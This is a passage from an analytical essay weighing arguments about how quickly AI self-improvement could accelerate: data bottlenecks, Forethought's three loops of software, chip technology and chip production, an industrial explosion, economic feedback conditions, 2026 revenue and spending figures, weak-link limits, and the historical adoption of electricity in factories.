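One objection to Reed's argument is that not every skill needs its own practice. An AI that could plan experiments and notice its own mistakes might use the same abilities in drug design or logistics. Reed finds this expectation in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which describes a future in which automated researchers improve their algorithms until they can solve robotics and much else.

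The evidence from current models mostly supports Reed. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Tom Davidson's research group Forethought, is the fullest case against the data objection. Even it accepts that trained networks are bad at transferring what they learn to new tasks, and gives the example of a network that has learned chess but can't play Go. A commenter under Reed's essay objects that models sometimes start to generalise abruptly after long training. That would make past experience a poor guide, but the commenter grants that nobody knows when the change would come.

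Reed also told the AI news site Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that a shortage of data would slow the automation of AI research itself. The work requires research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of the knowledge involved is in people's heads. Forethought agrees that this could cause a significant delay. Still, AI research is the one kind of work where a laboratory can observe the real workplace directly. When a model fails there, the staff can study what went wrong, record how a good researcher would have done it and try again.

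### Could a better learner make up for the missing data?

In its main reply, Forethought disputes Reed's claim that better sample efficiency can't help. It argues that data for most jobs doesn't need to exist in advance, because AI researchers would first discover a learning algorithm that needs as little experience as a person does, and the resulting system would then learn each job after starting it. The potential gain is large, since Forethought estimates that today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (word fragments) as a human processes in a lifetime. Cunningham and colleagues cite related research suggesting that most algorithmic progress already works by getting more out of the same data.

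The reply distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and Go. The transformer design was first used for text and is now also used for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savanna but can also do string theory.

These examples aren't equally strong. AlphaZero shows that one method can work in different domains that a computer can simulate exactly, such as chess and Go, which Reed has no reason to dispute. The transformer moved to messier domains, but it needed a lot of data in each one. The human brain is the best example, because it learns new jobs from little experience. However, evolution tested brains on a wide range of real problems, and Reed argues that a laboratory would need such problems to tell which of two learning algorithms was better.

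Forethought suggests that researchers could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test whether it also learns accounting software, World of Warcraft or an obscure government IT system, along with a few real-world tasks. A method that could learn such different tasks would probably learn the next unfamiliar one too. This seems a good answer for office work on a computer. It is weaker for physical work and for dealing with people, because even the hardest digital test leaves out much of what makes those jobs difficult.

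Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher that can't learn as a child does would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. That objection doesn't settle much, since engineers can build aircraft without being able to fly themselves. But engineers do need to test the aircraft, and Reed's argument is about testing. One of the AI 2027 scenario's writers, replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, named continual learning as their only serious disagreement.

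Even a very quick learner would make mistakes, and mistakes on the job have worse consequences than mistakes in a game. Narayanan counts these consequences, along with the scarcity of data, among the things that slow AI down. Transformer cites the case study of self-driving cars that he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, in which developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours because safety limited how fast each version could learn. Narayanan told Cotra that convincing simulations, or a large transfer of skill from games to open-ended tasks, would be strong evidence against his position.

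### Could data shortages stall the research loop?

Forethought also considers whether a lack of data could stop a software intelligence explosion before it produced a better learner. Following Bradley, it distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning which skills appear in it at all. Quantity matters least, because experiments can reuse the same data.

Data quality is harder to improve. Laboratories have relied on skilled people to do it. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. Once AI outperforms the best people, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

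Today's models learned about transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and code files, but a technique that an AI invented last week will have no such coverage. AI could therefore match people on existing methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax.

It predicts that these problems will slow the explosion without stopping it, and says they are unlikely to more than double its length. Suppose one step would have taken four months and the next one month. With these problems, they might take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much faster. This works only if the problems slow each step by about the same proportion. If good examples became harder to produce the further AI got beyond human experts, each step could be slowed more than the last, and the acceleration might disappear.

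### Could the laboratories buy the data?

The simplest reply to Reed is that laboratories can buy the data they lack. Transformer reports that they now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson told the site, "The market economy will find a way." Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience in that occupation within four months.

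The cost looks manageable but not trivial. At Project Mercury's rate, four months of full-time work by 1,000 people would cost about $100 million, so doing this for a thousand occupations would cost about $100 billion. Filming people who are already at work would cost much less, because their employers pay their wages.

A shortage of experts and time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of top experts to hire is limited, and that going too fast would "just produce slop". Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that collecting the data would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and such delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years.

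Firms may also refuse to take part, because their private data often protects them from competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive arrangements would solve this, with each firm's data training an AI that works only for that firm. Assuming the better learner already exists, Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, since no firm could hold out for long once a rival had adopted it.

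Recordings also don't answer Hayek's point, because they would show how customers and negotiators behaved towards other people before AI changed what each side expected. If Bradley is right that tasks shift as AI spreads, laboratories would need new recordings as their own products changed the work.

### Coupling as a cause of general ability

In Bostrom's sequence, a system becomes enormously capable and then makes contact with the outside world. In Reed's account, the contact comes first and produces the general ability. A model becomes good at running hospitals by working in them, so a laboratory must reach hospitals, get permission to work there and wait while patients come and go. How fast institutions let AI in therefore partly determines how fast AI improves.

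The reply that a laboratory could buy the data does not change this order. A laboratory that records 1,000 workers in every occupation has already involved a large part of the economy, so if the plan worked, it would show only that Reed's process could be quick. Forethought's better learner is a more serious challenge. It would also need outside experience to master particular jobs, but its ability to master them would come from research done in private. If a laboratory can find and test such a learner on digital tasks, coupling would still be a cause of skill at particular jobs but not of general ability.

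A lab-first developer gains by holding back its best model, but Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that doing so would hurt a developer whose models learned mainly from use. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. Under continual learning, a competitor with an initially worse model would have gained ground in those four months by learning from customers.

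Patel also thinks the best model would attract the most work and so learn the most, which would widen its lead. In December 2025 he had expected no runaway advantage, because rivals would quickly copy early versions of the method. Both could be true, since a method is easier to copy than years of experience. He expects experience to bring diminishing returns. In a passage that a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he writes that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less.

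Reed thinks the advantage belongs partly to whoever owns the workplaces. In his view, firms and governments with detailed records of real work have far more power over the laboratories than they realise, and he cites Ukraine as a government already using that power.

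## The view that the economy and industry are part of the loop

Besides data, a laboratory needs other people to design and make its chips and generate its electricity, and customers or investors to pay for it all. Writers who take the economic view count this work as part of self-improvement. If better AI raises output, and some of the extra output buys chips and data that make AI better again, then a chip plant belongs to the process as much as a research team does. Even if software research ran into diminishing returns, self-improvement could continue through factories and markets, slowly at first and perhaps very quickly later.

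### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, divides the process into three loops. In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering of a frontier laboratory, and better algorithms produce a better model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking now done by researchers at Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Existing factories can then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and also mine and transport the materials, so the world gets more chips as well as better ones.

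| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must automate | All AI research | All research on computing hardware | All labour in building and running chip factories |
| How long one turn takes | About 3 months to train a new model, less for post-training | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | Years to build new factories |
| Countries most involved | The United States | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |
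| Who holds power | Owners of chips and algorithms, perhaps one company | Also the semiconductor firms, indirectly | Also mining, construction and energy firms |
| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |

The rows on countries and power assume that the loops further left are already running, because Forethought expects the loops to start in that order. Software should come first because it is entirely virtual, and a laboratory can watch its own researchers and generate its own training data. Chip engineers pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, inside firms that the laboratories don't own, and they often need a physical experiment to test an idea. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI to progress. A developer in a hurry would also start with the improvements that bring the quickest returns,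 like Yudkowsky's investor, who leaves factories until last.

If software improvements are enough for rapid, accelerating progress, the result is the explosion that lab-first writers expect. If progress also needs better chips, Forethought calls it an AI-technology explosion, and if it needs more chip factories as well, a full-stack explosion. A loop accelerates when doubling the work that goes in more than doubles what comes out. Software is close to that threshold. Chips have a better record, with roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. Forethought expects fewer than five in future, because AI would replace only the thinking part of that research and chips will get closer to physical limits, but it still expects more than one. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% with chip production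 added.

Production gets the best odds because, if robots can make everything that goes into robots and factories, twice as many robots can make twice as much, and any improvement in their design raises the return further. This works only if nothing else runs short. The paper argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer raw materials. It also acknowledges that its odds ignore regulation and war, and would be lower if they were included.

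The loops differ in how much they can still grow. Forethought guesses that software could still multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by about $10^{12}$, chip technology by a further $10^{6}$, and chip production by $10^{5}$ with energy captured on Earth. The software figure is the least certain. With this much room for growth, even a process that starts slowly could become extremely fast. In a "gradual" scenario, software and better chips don't accelerate progress without new factories, so progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as industry grows. In a "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, and further acceleration then depends on industrial growth. Forethought finds both fairly plausible, along with a rapid scenario in which software improves enough to shorten the delays in the other loops.

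In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, AI becomes significantly superhuman only after a long industrial expansion, which reverses Bostrom's order. This also changes who has power. A company in a software explosion needs nobody else for a while and could pull far ahead of every rival. Once it needs new chips, TSMC has some power too, because it still owns the plants even if AI does all its research. According to the paper, a full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and authoritarian governments might have an edge.

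### The industrial explosion

Chip factories are one case of a more general process in which machines make the machines that make everything else. In what they call a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) sketch how this process might unfold. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research and leave fewer records to train on. Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI, and they guess that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Even a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them, whereas a company that trains a powerful model can run millions of copies at once.

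In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get advice as they work. This stage needs no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, once. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

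This estimate looks generous. The factors overlap, since the best firms are so productive partly because they employ good workers. Better equipment also helps them, and advice can't supply that, though the estimate allows for this by assuming that AI brings firms only part of the way to the top. A tenfold rise in output would also need far more material and energy, which better instructions can save but not replace.

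The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Once robots can do all physical work, including making robots, their number can grow without human labor. A network of factories could do this together, each making parts for machines that make other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take with today's hardware if AI could control a robot as well as people control their own bodies.

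By one estimate, American manufacturers in 2022 produced about half as much value as their physical capital was worth. If all of this output went into new factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that time by a factor of two to four.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as a very good worker, might do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a share of the cost of an existing factory, and a fast-growing robot population would need new factories, which currently take one to two years to build. Building them in weeks would be very expensive, if it is possible at all. After correcting for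 this, and for cheaper labour in making the robots, the estimate is again about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates, though. Their main text settles on roughly a year, while their appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". How long a large expansion takes depends heavily on this difference and on how quickly robots get cheaper. Based on the record of other industries, they expect the stock of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows how long a thousandfold expansion (ten doublings) would take under each assumption, if the doubling time halves in steps.

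| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 (the average for the whole economy) | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Growth rate never rises | 10 years | 30 years |

A thousandfold expansion in 16 years would still be faster than any industrial growth in history, but governments and competitors would see it coming.

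In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines, which are quicker to make than large ones, would build almost any structure. Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines capable of rebuilding an economy could double, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that physics allows things with brains to replicate quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that factories could match that speed, since a fly doesn't have to make steel or chips.

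They expect energy to set the final limit. About 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used as little energy as a human body. The world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025, so the limit is about a billion times higher. Long before then, growth could be slowed by some kind of equipment that doesn't get cheaper as more of it is made, which they call a big uncertainty. People could also decide to stop expanding production.

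### The condition for an economic loop

Cunningham and colleagues put the economy into the growth equations. Greater AI capability raises economic output, which pays for more chips. Extra activity also generates data, and both the chips and the data raise capability again. The loop accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in capability, after going round every route, comes back as more than 1%. They add up three routes, which can be written in simplified notation as

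$$c + y\,b + y\,d > 1$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the software loop, in which capability improves algorithms and algorithms improve capability. The term $y$ is the percentage rise in output when capability rises by 1%. Output feeds back into capability in two ways. The term $b$ is how much capability rises when training compute and data both grow by 1%. The term $d$ is how much it eventually rises when a laboratory has 1% more compute for experiments and running AI researchers, because that research finds better algorithms. The model assumes that spending on chips and data keeps pace with output.

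The $y\,b$ route works without new algorithms, as long as sales pay for bigger training runs. If $y$ is zero, meaning better AI doesn't raise output, the condition depends only on the software loop.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. With made-up values of 0.6 for $c$, 1.2 for $b$ and 0.8 for $d$, the software loop alone is too weak to accelerate, and the whole loop accelerates only if $y$ is above 0.2. If a 1% better model raises GDP by 0.02%, $y$ is 0.02 and the sum is 0.64, so there is no acceleration. If the same 1% raises the company's revenue by 0.5%, $y$ is 0.5 and the sum is 1.6. One laboratory could therefore be accelerating while GDP hardly changes, since its revenue is so small next to GDP that it could double several times before anyone noticed the effect there.

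The reading through one firm assumes that the firm can buy more chips without driving up their price. That is roughly true of a single laboratory, but not of all laboratories together unless chip production increases. In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. The rise could be temporary, but it is also what one would expect if AI companies' incomes were growing faster than the supply of chips. In that case, the companies would mostly be outbidding other users for chips until new production catches up.

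Nobody has measured all the elasticities in the full condition, which has five more than the condition for the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave those five for later work, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They calibrate only the software loop and find that it falls below the threshold.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and output funds more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The other sectors would therefore need to change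 surprisingly little, but full automation of software research is a very strong assumption, and people disagree about whether automation would spread fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

### Money going in

The loop is easiest to see in company revenue. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* reported this and a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new chips, which Anthropic said it needed both to serve customers and to build better models. The run rate reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

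Anthropic's revenue growth was already slowing by then. Fortune (2026) reported that quarterly revenue more than doubled, from $4.73 billion at the start of the year to $11.5 billion in the second quarter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reported a 45% rise to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic earned $1.70 that quarter for every dollar it spent on compute, so at least for now its sales covered its compute costs.

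Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The total equals about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. This spending plan works only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which means the loop has to continue.

OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stuck at about $50 billion a year through October and November, nearly 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, attributes this largely to a disappointing successor, GPT-6.2. The company has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and recently cut back a funding round and its target valuation. This is decent evidence that better models bring in more money, since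 a model that customers liked less brought in less. It also suggests that a weak release could slow the loop well before factory constraints did.

Most of the spending comes from larger firms. ColoradoBiz reported that five leading American technology companies expected to spend about $700 billion, roughly the size of Sweden's economy, on AI infrastructure and other big projects in 2026. By October, four of them alone (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. Tom's Hardware put those four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion.

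The supply of chips is growing too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. That is still faster than the four firms' 1.8-fold rise in planned spending, which suggests that some of the growth comes from better chips rather than more money. The comparison is loose because capital budgets also cover buildings and things unrelated to AI. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

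### AI raising production

Investment in an AI data centre counts towards GDP as soon as construction starts, even if nobody ever uses the building. But the loop runs through the whole economy only if AI raises other firms' output. These two effects are easy to confuse because both appear in growth figures as an "AI boost".

The boom in AI investment is clear in American growth figures. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that spending on AI added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that the boost would have been larger if less of the equipment had been imported. Net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 points off growth. A year earlier, the Harvard economist Jason Furman had calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would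 have been 0.1% without data centres and related technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His calculation removes that spending without accounting for what the same workers and money would have done otherwise, so it doesn't show how much poorer the country would have been without AI.

There are far fewer signs that AI itself raises production. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise GDP, and describe AI's measured contribution as small relative to its measured capabilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

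In the condition above, $y$ looks substantial for an AI company and close to zero for a country. Part of this may be a measurement problem, since GDP misses some of the value that people get from cheap or free tools. But laboratories buy chips with revenue and borrowed money, so they can't use this unmeasured value to buy more.

### AI in chip design and robotics

Within the hardware loops, AI is furthest along in chip design, the part most like software. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), AI agents designed an accelerator, a specialised chip for running AI models, in 80 hours. The chip speeds up a method for compressing the working memory that a language model uses as it writes. This is a small example of the chip technology loop, because the chip would make AI systems cheaper to run. The system's developers had found its previous version weak at reasoning about a chip's architecture and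 timing, and dependent on very precise instructions.

Engineers at Qualcomm and Berkeley are applying similar methods to radio chips, whose design is labour-intensive and depends heavily on experts' experience. In *RFChipAgent*, Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents choose circuit layouts for an amplifier, tune them and check them in simulation, under human supervision. They report substantial savings in design effort. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) predicts that fully autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved, but presents this as an opinion.

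Designing a chip is only part of making one. An agent can run faulty code, see the error and try again within seconds, but a mistake found after manufacturing begins can require new masks, the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern, and another round in the factory. Finishing a design in 80 hours therefore saves little time if the chip then takes months to manufacture, although it lets engineers try many more designs before choosing one. There is also less evidence about AI inside the factories. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a McKinsey analysis from August that reports gains in particular uses, but notes that this is not causal evidence about a whole plant's output.

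Robotics is further behind. The world had fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025, and many were built as companions or for social interaction, so they would be no use on a building site. Costs may be falling quickly. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that they had recently dropped by 40% a year, when the bank had expected 15–20%. But cheaper robots aren't enough, because Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times start only once AI can control a robot as well as a person controls their own body. The 2026 investment figures don't show that this point is close, and most of the money is going into data centres.

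### Factories, power and permits

New chip plants and power lines take years to build, and the loop can't run faster than its slowest essential step. The economic camp mostly builds this limit into its forecasts. Forethought expects a full-stack explosion to be the least sudden kind for this reason, and in its gradual scenario these delays are why progress starts at an ordinary pace. Even if the first cycle is long, later ones could be very fast if each cycle shortens the next.

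Much growth also needs no new factories. Nvidia can often start printing a new chip design without delay, while a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first. Existing plants can switch to AI chips, and car makers could convert their car lines to make robots when demand rises. Better chips also let data centres do more computing with limited power. Since 2024, the record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The power record therefore rises about 2.3-fold a year and the computing record about 3.3-fold, so each unit of power supports roughly 40% more computing every year.

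Large projects can also go faster than usual. Davidson and Hadshar note that very ambitious factories have gone up in under a year, citing Tesla's plant in Shanghai, and that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times. These examples support a doubling time of a year or two, but not one of a few weeks. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the cost of building factories 50 times faster than today to be very large. Whether AI could find a way to avoid that cost is a guess, and the evidence from 2026 covers faster design much better than faster construction.

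Permits are harder to put into a model. Besides the cancellations in early 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion in American data-centre projects cancelled over three years because of local opposition. That is about an eighth of what the largest technology firms planned to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition hasn't yet stopped the boom. But a town can refuse a data centre however good the design inside it is, and more people will be able to refuse as self-improvement moves from software into mines, power stations and factories.

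## The view that organisations and laws set the pace

A town that refuses a data centre slows AI development, and hospitals, courts and ordinary firms can slow the use of AI. A fourth group of writers thinks the speed of adoption matters more than how fast the laboratories move. However quickly a model improves, people still have to build products from it, learn to use them, reorganise their work and change the rules. Laboratories could therefore stay far ahead of everyone else for a long time.

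### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave this view its name in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because a better method must pass through several slow stages before it changes the economy. The stages below come from the essay, and the obstacles come from the slides for Narayanan's World Bank talk about it.

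| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A model that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Many people have to agree |

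Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes two of their examples. A tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The second example is now too old to show much about current use, but it still illustrates the gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

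In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't think a disappointing model supports their view or that a breakthrough counts against it. Testing their view requires evidence about adoption rather than about progress in the laboratories.

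They also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with their central claim, because if AI cannot change the limits, those limits should constrain a self-improving AI too. The concession makes sense only if a sufficiently capable system might help people get round the limits, as their critics say.

### The 2026 revision

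In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement, which they thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving. By November 2026 it was the first item on their research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit, STABL, to study it and the obstacles to AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capabilities will.

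They take the automation of AI research seriously and have tested it. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that the agents couldn't replace a research team, but weaker evidence about how much agents speed up a laboratory whose staff still choose the questions.

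The revision also changes how Kapoor and colleagues treat obstacles. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI makes drugs easy to discover and clinical trials become the obstacle, they think the next step is to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. That makes the view more useful to a health ministry, but less definite as a forecast. None of their four main theses repeats the estimate of decades, and if institutions can be reformed, the past speed of change doesn't directly predict the future speed.

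### Weak links

Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a month and must be done in order. If AI speeds up nine of them but the last, a legal review, still takes a month, the project takes at least a month.

| Speed-up of the nine steps | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 |
| 2 times | 5.5 months | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 months | 5.3 times |
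| 100 times | 1.09 months | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 1 month | 10 times |

If AI cannot shorten one month of a ten-month project, the project can never run more than ten times faster, however capable the AI becomes. If the step it cannot shorten takes six months, as a clinical trial might, the limit is about 1.7 times. A trial that has to follow patients for a year takes at least a year, even if an AI designed the drug.

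A firm could respond by running many projects at once, which would raise its output even though each project still took a month. But the same legal department would have to review them all, so output would then depend on how many lawyers the firm could move to reviews. If a public regulator did the reviews, output would depend on the regulator's budget.

AI benchmarks mostly test the fast steps in a piece of work. According to *Harder Than the Task* (2026), much of the difficulty of work in organisations comes from the structures around a task, and few benchmarks measure that difficulty. So a model's scores can rise steeply while offices finish their work hardly any faster.

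Economists have a more general version. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model total output $Y$ as a combination of many tasks $Y_i$:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below 1, which makes every task essential: even an infinite amount of all the others leaves output finite. Take ten equal tasks and let nine become unlimited while the tenth stays as it was. Output then rises by a factor of $10^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 that is 10, the same as in the project above. With $\sigma$ at 0.25 it is only 2.2, and with $\sigma$ at 0.8 it is 10,000. (Gains would be larger if workers left the automated tasks and moved to the tenth, as the full model allows.)

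The strength of the weak-link argument therefore depends on the estimate of $\sigma$. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%. The formula gives 19% when $\sigma$ is 0.2, but GDP would double if $\sigma$ were 0.5.

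Weak links also delay an explosion without ruling it out, and the length of the delay depends on how fast automation spreads. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even their fastest scenario has growth of only 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% because he expects automation to come sooner.

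### The same argument inside the laboratories

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies this reasoning to AI research itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2026, he accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run all night to lower a single error score, but a good general model needs many improvements that work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar hype about automated model design during his doctorate (2017–2022), but it never changed his job.

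Another obstacle is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. The agents also tend to propose similar ideas, because they are copies of similar models. Eventually the judgement of a few top researchers and the time experiments take would limit progress. A smaller obstacle, Lambert adds, is that people in charge must still decide which project gets the computers. He doubts they would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI systems working alone.

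A laboratory slowed by its own managers can change its procedures the same week, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so, but it can't change a drug regulator's requirements for a clinical trial. Lambert's argument is therefore stronger for experiments, which take computing time whoever runs them, than for internal meetings and approvals.

Fast progress in 2026 doesn't refute him either. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled came after he wrote, and it is hard to reconcile with a straight-line trend. But the table above shows that a weak link still allows large gains at first, since speeding up the nine steps tenfold gives more than half of the possible improvement. A laboratory could therefore report a doubling whether it was approaching such a limit or at the start of an explosion.

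### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan cites the electrification of factories, one of the best documented cases, as the historical precedent in his slides. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes it using the accounts of engineers who were there. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

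Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. At first, many replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some fuel, but the entire cost of driving the machinery was probably closer to 5% than 10% of the cost of production. Factories gained more when they gave each small group of machines its own motor, and later gave one to each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. In 1901 one engineer summarised reports of 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

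American factories took decades to switch to electric motors, which supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. David (1990) puts the halfway point roughly two decades after the 5% mark. Manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power, though a shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its old shafts in 1962.

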